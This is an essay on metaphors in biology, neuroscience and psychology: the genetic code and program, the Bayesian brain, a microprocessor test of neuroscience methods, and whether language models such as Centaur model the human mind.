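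The historian Lily Kay objected to the term "genetic code". In *Who Wrote the Book of Life?* (2000) she argued that a code, strictly speaking, turns one message into another, whereas biologists have only a table of correlations between molecules. She traced their talk of codes and information to the communication science of the Second World War and the Cold War. The way the table was worked out partly supports her, since mathematicians and physicists spent years devising ingenious codes, and two biochemists then found the first entry in the table by experiment.

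The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith found "code" more useful in a paper of the same year, *On the Theoretical Role of "Genetic Coding"*. He thinks it helps to explain how cells put amino acids in the right order, but that biologists go wrong when they extend it further. A gene can code for the sequence of a protein, but not for long legs or a quick temper, because many other causes come between the protein and the trait. This seems a better verdict than Kay's, because "code" now has a definite meaning in biology, whatever cryptographers mean by it, and biologists' claims that use the word can be wrong.

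### The genetic program

The term "genetic program" entered biology in 1961, when François Jacob and Jacques Monod wrote of a program of protein synthesis in the genome. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr used similar language that year. Jacob and Monod had good evidence that some genes control others. In the bacterium they studied, a protein blocks the genes for digesting milk sugar until the sugar is present.

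The historian and philosopher Evelyn Fox Keller asked where the genetic program is supposed to be. In *The Century of the Gene* (2000) she pointed out that material other than DNA in a fertilised egg helps determine which genes are active. One could equally describe the DNA as data and the rest of the cell as the machinery that processes it. Keller accepted that vague metaphors can help researchers begin work before they have exact concepts, but she thought the program metaphor had led biologists to credit DNA with what the whole cell does.

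Cloning shows how little the metaphor of a genetic program rules out. In 1996 researchers in Scotland put the nucleus of a cell from a sheep's udder into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, and the egg grew into Dolly the sheep. People who think the program is in DNA could say that the nucleus contained the complete instructions, while people who think it is in the egg could say that the egg made udder DNA behave like the DNA of an embryo. It is hard to think of a result that either group would count as a refutation, and nobody has a table of the program's instructions that others could check.

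Biologists have detailed models of how particular genes switch one another on and off as an embryo develops. They can predict which genes will stay silent if they block another. These models are testable, but their predictions don't depend on calling them programs.

### Is the brain Bayesian?

The same image in the eye can come from a small object nearby or a large one far away, so seeing involves some guesswork. According to the *Bayesian brain hypothesis*, the brain combines new evidence with prior expectations roughly as Bayes's theorem requires, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Its supporters have applied it to perception, movement, learning, the placebo effect and schizophrenia.

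Mangalam (2025) argues in *The myth of the Bayesian brain* that defenders of the Bayesian brain hypothesis have never settled whether it is a metaphor or a mechanism. He writes that when critics ask how nerve cells could represent probabilities, defenders retreat to saying that the brain behaves *as if* it calculated them, then point to possible mechanisms in the cells if critics complain that this is vague.

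He also objects that the hypothesis can fit almost any result. Researchers can seldom observe a person's prior expectations, and often decide what they were after seeing the data. If someone takes a dim shape for a dog, researchers can say she had a strong expectation of dogs, and if she doesn't, they can say she had a weak one. The technical terms also change meaning. "Precision" may mean how strongly a group of nerve cells responds, how much attention someone pays, or how confident she feels.

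Mangalam's tone is deliberately sharp, and parts of his glossary are closer to satire than analysis. He also admits that the mathematics lets researchers "derive specific, testable predictions", which is hard to reconcile with calling the whole approach unfalsifiable. The admission points to the best reply to that charge, which Thomas Griffiths and three colleagues made in 2012 when they answered an earlier critique by Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis. They described Bayesian statistics as a framework for building models. Experiments test the models one at a time, and researchers will abandon a framework that keeps producing bad ones.

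An experiment that Marc Ernst and Martin Banks published in 2002 shows how such a test can work. People judged the height of a ridge by sight, by touch, or by both. Suppose someone's visual judgments vary with a standard deviation of 3 millimetres and her judgments by touch with one of 4. If she combines them in the best way, each sense gets a weight proportional to 1 divided by its variance:

weight of sight = (1/3²) ÷ (1/3² + 1/4²) = 0.64

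Touch has the remaining weight of 0.36. If the ridge looks 52 millimetres high and feels 57, she should judge it to be 53.8. Her judgments using both senses should have a standard deviation of 2.4 millimetres, which is lower than with either sense alone.

Averaging the two senses would give 2.5, which is hard to tell from 2.4, so it helps to make one sense less precise. If blurring the image raises the variation in sight to 8 millimetres, the best combination gives 3.6 and plain averaging gives 4.5. Ernst and Banks added noise to what people saw. They measured each sense separately, predicted the combined judgments from those measurements, and found a close match. They had no prior that they could adjust afterwards to improve the fit.

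Researchers have also proposed a mechanism for this task. In 2006, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues showed that if the activity of nerve cells varies roughly as recordings suggest, adding the activity of two groups of cells is enough to combine their evidence correctly. The more reliable signal produces more activity, so it automatically counts for more. Brains may not do it this way, but it is too harsh to call this part of the research "a metaphor without a mechanism".

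Mangalam is right that success in one task doesn't establish the general claim. People could learn to trust their more reliable sense without representing any probabilities. A 2018 review by Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison documented other experiments in which people combined evidence badly. In 2009, Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian proposed a harder test, which is to train people on one task and check whether they immediately apply what they have learned about probabilities to a new combination of tasks. Someone who had only memorised good responses would have to learn the new combination from scratch.

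"The brain is Bayesian" is too loose to test by itself, but some of the models people build under that name can be tested. The neuroscientist Karl Friston accepts something similar about his *free energy principle*, the most ambitious version of the idea, which says that living things act to minimise a mathematical measure related to surprise. He compares it to the principle of least action in physics and thinks tests apply to the particular models that use it, rather than to the principle itself.

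Another philosophical objection, made by Glock (2020) in *Minds, Brains, and Capacities*, is that only a whole animal can infer or believe anything, so "the brain infers" makes no literal sense. Even if he is right, it doesn't matter much here, because the prediction of 53.8 millimetres is about a person's judgment and can be tested without saying that her brain inferred it.

### Neuroscience on a games console

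Testing a claim about the brain also requires methods that can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested common neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a processor whose workings engineers know completely. The Apple I used this processor, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version.

Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough to simulate it. Jonas and Kording used this simulation to start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the games as the chip's behaviour, and each switch of a transistor from off to on as the firing of a nerve cell.

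| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", including some that hold data in time with the clock | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | Some transistors that only one game needs | They do simple jobs, such as adding, that have nothing to do with a particular game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few that respond strongly to brightness | The examples have no direct role in setting it |
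| Correlating 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in brains | What the coordination is for |
| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some true influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, both of which hold numbers | In Pitfall, the accumulator's influence on the registers |
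| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Matches with the clock and with the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip carries out instructions |

The results of disabling transistors were the easiest to misinterpret. Of the transistors tested, 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two and 186 for only one, while 1,565 made no difference. A researcher who knew nothing else about the chip might conclude that some of the 186 were specialized for Donkey Kong. The test was crude, since a game counted as working if the chip drew its first picture.

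The experiment shows that a system can produce results much like those from real brains even when those results don't reveal how it works. So finding that a nerve cell responds to brightness, or that a brain region has a rhythm, is not enough to show what that cell or region does. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the goal as highlighting such gaps in understanding.

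Jonas and Kording's chip study does not show that the same methods must fail on brains. They describe their use of the methods as naive, and recorded only the start of each game, with nobody playing. The chip is also far more fragile than a brain, which can often work around damage. They nevertheless see little reason to expect the methods to do better on brains. One chip is not enough to support that conclusion, because a method that works on the system it was designed for may still fail on an unfamiliar one. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises a different difficulty. Engineers understand a processor by dividing it into modules, and nobody knows whether the brain divides up in the same way.

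Jonas and Kording add that if they had known the chip contains circuits for addition, they could have looked for them. This supports Boyd's view that scientists need some idea of what they are looking for before they can describe it properly. An idea borrowed from a machine may be enough, provided that they can also discover that what it describes is absent.

### Checking a metaphor

Readers can apply a rough version of the test to the claim, often made by psychologists, that attention is a spotlight. The claim sounds plausible but explains very little as it stands.

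A metaphor can be tested if observation could settle at least one item in its neutral analogy, the features that might or might not hold for the thing described. Otherwise it is only a way of speaking. A spotlight has one beam and crosses the space in between when it moves, so comparing attention to a spotlight raises the questions of whether people can attend to two places at once and whether attention also crosses the space in between. In 2003 Matthias Müller and colleagues recorded electrical activity from people's brains and found that they could attend to two separate places for several seconds while ignoring the place between them, which would be impossible with a single beam.

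The next step is to look for disanalogies, especially ones that users of the metaphor don't mention. Attention, for example, has been compared to a spotlight. A spotlight illuminates whatever is in its path, but in 1984 the psychologist John Duncan found that people report two features of one object more accurately than one feature each of two overlapping objects. Somebody also has to aim a spotlight, so a theory of attention has to explain what directs attention. If supporters drop a feature of the metaphor only after an experiment has counted against it, critics can ask what they would still accept as a refutation.

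Finally, it helps to try a second source for the metaphor. In 1986, Charles Eriksen and James St. James compared attention to a zoom lens. A lens can take in a wide view with little detail or a narrow view with more, so people should do worse when they spread their attention over a larger area. A spotlight with a fixed beam gives no reason to expect this. Such a difference is worth testing by experiment. But when both sources lead to the same prediction, as heat and the imaginary fluid did for Maxwell, its success is no reason to prefer either.

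## Are language models becoming the next model of the mind?

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each word or part of a word is to come next in a text. It writes by picking a likely one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains how a language model works. The program turns each word into a long list of numbers, then adjusts the numbers layer by layer to fit the surrounding text. The numbers for "bat" may at first relate to both animals and sport, then lose their connection with animals if "baseball" came earlier. Developers train the program to predict enormous amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

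Chatbots answer questions, which looks more like thinking than anything a fountain or a telephone exchange does, so people can easily compare them with minds without a philosopher's prompting.

### LLMorphism

Comparing the mind to a language model might produce LLMorphism, which Capraro (2026) defines in *LLMorphism* as "the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model". People usually take fluent speech as a sign of a mind. Capraro worries that they may now reason in the other direction, concluding that if a machine can talk like a person, a person may think like the machine.

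He describes two routes to this belief. One is *analogical transfer*, which he bases on Gentner's structure-mapping. Someone notices that she and a chatbot both answer questions fluently, and infers that she too produces her answers by predicting one word at a time. The other is *metaphorical availability*. Words such as "prompt", "training data" and "hallucination" are in the news, so people may start using them for their own thoughts and mistakes. "Hallucination" described people before it described chatbots, so people would be applying it to themselves again with a new meaning, as they did with "memory" after engineers borrowed it.

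The inference is invalid because two systems can produce the same result in different ways, as a schoolchild and a cash register may when they add. Capraro accepts more modest comparisons, since people do predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. His definition of LLMorphism includes the word "biased", which will make it hard to measure. A questionnaire can show how many people agree that speech is next-word prediction, but it can less easily show whether they agree because chatbots are fluent or because they have read research on prediction in the brain.

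Capraro wrote in May 2026 that there was no direct evidence of how common the belief is or what effects it has, and no survey or experiment on it seems to have appeared since. In the nearest experiment, *Large language models have divergent effects on self perceptions*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people to rate their own abilities to act and to feel before and after seeing a language model's responses. Afterwards, people rated their own abilities higher but thought such abilities less uniquely human. If they had begun to see themselves as text generators, their self-ratings would probably have fallen. They may simply have come to believe that machines have more of these abilities.

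Language models seem to affect how people talk. Keller and Eisenmann cite a finding that "delve" and other words ChatGPT favours became more common in podcasts and academic talks after its release. But people can pick up "delve" without changing their view of the mind. Even if they also adopt "prompt" and "training data", the experiments on crime and politics suggest that changing words has only a small effect on opinions.

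Part of Capraro's case that people and models differ is out of date. Relying on work from 2024, he describes models as good at producing grammatical text but more limited in reasoning and knowledge of the world. Models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and have since solved much harder problems. But models still learn from vastly more text than any child hears, and they did not grow up with a body that gets hungry or hurt. Someone who thinks she is "just predicting the next word, like a chatbot" may misunderstand herself, and she also gets the chatbot wrong, because developers now train models to give good answers as well as to predict text.

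### Predicting brain activity

Saying that old friends "autocomplete" each other's sentences is a metaphor too loose to test. Neuroscientists have made narrower claims that brain recordings can contradict. Their usual method has four steps.

1. Volunteers listen to a story while researchers record their brain activity.
2. The researchers run the same story through a language model and collect the numbers that one of its layers produces for each word.
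3. Using most of the recording, they find the weighted sum of these numbers that best matches the activity at one place in the brain.
4. They use the same weights to predict the activity in the rest of the recording, and check how well the prediction correlates with what happened.

*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains, who listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers tested each of the 48 layers of the model GPT-2 XL against brain activity every 25 milliseconds, from two seconds before each word to two seconds after it. In the inferior frontal gyrus, a region important for language, the early layers best matched activity near the start of a word, and the deeper layers matched later activity. The correlation between a layer's depth and the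 time of its best match was 0.85 for words the model had guessed correctly. Two other language areas showed the same order, but an area close to where the brain first processes sound did not.

Goldstein and colleagues conclude that the model transforms words in a sequence like the one the brain follows over time. But neighbouring layers tend to contain similar numbers, so the 48 layers provide less evidence than 48 independent measurements would. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that bigger models predict brain recordings better, and *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) reports that models can predict them both when people speak and when they listen.

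But a model can predict brain activity without working like a brain. A French translation of a novel would help someone guess what is on a given page of the German translation, because both come from the same original. The translators may still have worked in different ways. Similarly, a model and a brain might both reflect what the words of a story mean but arrive at that meaning differently.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, tested this possibility with brain scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They compared BERT, a language model that represents a word as numbers that depend on its context, with FastText, which gives a word the same numbers wherever it appears. BERT predicted activity across much of the brain in all three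 languages, but the simpler FastText did at least as well. The BERT layers that predicted activity best did not get consistently deeper from sensory areas to areas that handle more abstract information. The predictions were also weak, with an average correlation of at most 0.038 in any large brain network, where 1 would be perfect.

These results don't flatly contradict Goldstein's. The scanner took one image every two seconds, too slowly to show the timing that the electrodes picked up, and BERT is a smaller and older kind of model. Context also made some difference. In 46 of 416 brain regions, BERT's last layer added information that its first list of numbers lacked. But the success of FastText suggests that much of the match comes from the meanings of individual words, so the match is poor evidence that brains and language models process sentences in the same way.

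*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) goes further by reanalysing three sets of recordings, one of which seems to be Goldstein's podcast data, to compare real models with deliberately useless substitutes. Some substitutes were random numbers, and others were a model's own numbers shifted in time so that they no longer lined up with the words. Such substitutes can still correlate with brain activity, because stories and brain signals both change gradually. The real models beat a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but in none of those did they also beat the best substitute.

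Jia also checked whether the tests could detect a genuine match. In one set of recordings, activity in one session resembled activity in another closely enough to pass a test that every model failed. The podcast recordings did not pass this test, so it is hard to interpret a model's failure on the same data. The result shows that a positive correlation is not enough evidence that a model works like a brain, though Jia does not present it as a general verdict on language models.

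### Centaur

Researchers can compare language models with people's choices as well as with their brain recordings. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, covering more than ten million choices by 60,092 participants, and called the trained model Centaur. A typical passage lists which buttons a participant pressed and what she won, and the model predicts her next press.

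The researchers tested Centaur on participants left out of its training data. They scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person did. Centaur's average score corresponds to a probability of about 64%, against 57% for existing psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. It also still predicted behaviour well when the researchers changed the experiments, for example by replacing a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, or by offering three slot machines instead of two.

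Part of this lead may come from how the researchers set up the comparison. Psychologists usually fit their models to each person separately, but here the researchers used one set of values for everybody. Centaur, however, could adapt to each person by reading their earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions that participants read. On four tasks, they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the psychological models on all four tasks, although following the order would have meant answering "J" every time. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the list of choices, Centaur still outperformed those models on two tasks. They conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat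 their last answer.

The result when Centaur saw only people's choices is the most informative, because in the other versions it could have worked out the task from the descriptions of each round. It also exposes a weakness in the psychological models, which evidently miss regularities in the order of people's choices. Centaur still did best with the original instructions, so it makes some use of them. An outside researcher said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the wider research programme was "not refuted", but that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof.

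In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues point out that predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like her. Suppose she makes 100 choices between two slot machines and switches once, when the better machine stops paying. A model that always repeats her previous choice will correctly predict 98 of the next 99. But if it has to play by itself, it will never switch. When they let Centaur play such a game using its own choices, its choices shifted only weakly, and in some runs it never adapted.

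They also found that Centaur didn't reproduce a well-known pattern in another game, where people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur scored about as well as people in this game and explored about as much. The two teams measured different things, which may explain some of the disagreement, but they can't both be right about whether Centaur plays this game like a person.

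Another criticism is that Centaur would explain nothing even if it matched human behaviour perfectly. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that a theory of the mind has to rule some things out. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could learn to predict that pattern if it were in the training data. Binz and colleagues did find that Centaur predicted human players in economic games much better than artificial players (64% against 35%), but that probably reflects its training on human data more than any built-in limit on what it could learn.

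Jeffrey Bowers, who had earlier criticised Bayesian models of the mind, makes a similar complaint with his colleagues in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. According to O'Grady (2025) in *Science*, critics found that Centaur recalls far more digits than people can and gives superhuman reaction times. Yet its uncertainty about a choice is a better predictor of how long people take to make it than the psychological models' uncertainty. Centaur seems to have learned a good deal about which choices people find hard, without having their limits.

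The best reply to Bowers and Orr is that researchers can use Centaur to find a theory even if Centaur isn't one itself. Binz and colleagues studied how people choose between two products that four experts have rated. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, produced the rule that people pick the product with more good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, in which people followed a reliable expert against the majority. The researchers changed the rule to combine both considerations. The new rule, which anyone can read, fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

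Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of search in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. AI agents proposed theories and designed experiments, and Centaur replaced the human participants. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people. The better theory had a typical error of about 14 percentage points in predicting how often people would choose each product, compared with about 33 for "take the best", an older theory in which people decide by the most reliable rating that differs between the products. Theories from the same kind of search with human participants did slightly better, but the agents had developed them on the same ten experiments.

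Some of the same people worked on Centaur, and the task resembled one in its training data. Even so, this result is hard to dismiss, because the theories had to predict people's behavior, not Centaur's. It also fits with Namazova's findings, because a stand-in for people can make many mistakes and still help choose between two theories, as long as it is right where the theories disagree.

### Has the technology explained human language?

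In *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, Popescu-Belis (2026) concludes that language technology has not substantially deepened our understanding of how people process language. He briefly reviews how the two subjects separated. Early translation programs followed linguists' theories: they analysed a sentence's grammar, worked out its logical meaning and then built a sentence in the other language. From the 1990s, programs that learned from word frequencies did better, and a team leader reportedly said that his system improved whenever he fired a linguist.

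Popescu-Belis also thinks that language models are a poor model of how people learn language. Young children hear at most a few thousand words a day and learn by interacting with other speakers. A child who heard 5,000 words a day would hear about 18 million in ten years, whereas Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. This is good evidence that children and language models learn differently, but they could still process a sentence in similar ways once they have learned.

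He does not discuss the brain recordings or Centaur, the most obvious evidence against his conclusion, but they weaken it only a little. Goldstein's study suggests an order in which the brain might process words, but Yang's and Jia's results leave it unclear how much the brain and the models share. The rules researchers found with Centaur are about choosing products. Popescu-Belis also points out that the better the models get at language, the less their makers seem to understand how they do it. This is close to Chirimuuta's worry that a machine nobody understands cannot explain a brain.

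### Parrots and printing presses

People also use metaphors to describe the models themselves. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", by which they meant that it strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. A reader who accepts this metaphor will expect a model to repeat or reshuffle what it has read and to fail at new problems. Models now solve new mathematical problems, so this expectation was wrong. Whether they understand what they write is a separate question, which mathematical results alone may not settle.

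In 2025 the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and two colleagues proposed that large models are a "cultural and social technology", like writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies. Such technologies help people use what others have learned. This description leads a reader to ask who controls the models and whose knowledge they pass on, questions about institutions that the parrot metaphor does not prompt. But it gives little idea of what a model can do alone, such as prove a theorem, because a printing press does nothing similar.

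*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects both the claim that models think like humans and the claim that they understand nothing. It credits models with substantial understanding in limited areas, such as multi-step reasoning, but notes that they lack bodies and don't keep learning from experience as people do. Though less memorable than the parrot metaphor, this description is more useful to someone deciding what to trust a model with.

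The choice of description may matter less than writers suppose. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 participants news stories that described models in either human or computational terms, and the wording made no difference to the mental abilities they attributed to the models. Chen, Kim and colleagues showed 470 people short videos presenting models as machines, tools or companions, and a 2026 paper by largely the same team reports that the companion version affects the mental abilities people attribute to models. The companion video may have changed more than the metaphor, which could explain why it had an effect when the news stories did not.

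### Does the tools-to-theories pattern fit?

Gigerenzer argues that researchers model the mind on the tools they use to evaluate theories. If he is right, language models should be an obvious source of new theories when scientists use them for that purpose. Their use spread quickly, and Keller and Eisenmann cite a survey in which 30% of scientists said in 2023 that they had used them to help write papers. But asking a chatbot to tidy prose is not the kind of use Gigerenzer meant.

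The brain studies are closer to what he had in mind. Neuroscientists used the numbers inside language models to predict recordings of brain activity. Goldstein and colleagues now treat the models' principles, including next-word prediction and learning from errors, as candidates for how the brain works. But the idea that the brain predicts is older than these models, as the Bayesian brain hypothesis shows. Ideas also passed from the study of the mind to the technology, as they had with McCulloch and Pitts's neurons. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman described a network that learned to predict the next word in a sentence, and engineers later built language models on networks of this kind.

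Binz and colleagues could include in Centaur's data only experiments that they could write out in words, a limit they acknowledge and that Gigerenzer would call a fingerprint of the tool. Researchers who rely on such data may come to think of the mind mainly as something that reads a description and picks an answer. So far, though, the theories found with Centaur's help are short rules for weighing ratings, which look nothing like a language model. One of their starting points was "take the best", which Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed in 1996. Binz and colleagues used a language model to search for theories, whereas Kelley turned the analysis of variance itself into a theory of the mind.

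There is even less evidence about acceptance, because no survey seems to have compared researchers who use language models heavily with those who don't. Capraro thinks familiarity could make people more likely to see the mind as a language model, or less likely if they learn how the models work. At least one researcher has worked closely with Centaur without accepting it as a theory. Younes Strittmatter co-wrote Namazova's critique in 2025 and a year later was joint first author of the study that used Centaur in place of human participants and then tested its theories on people.
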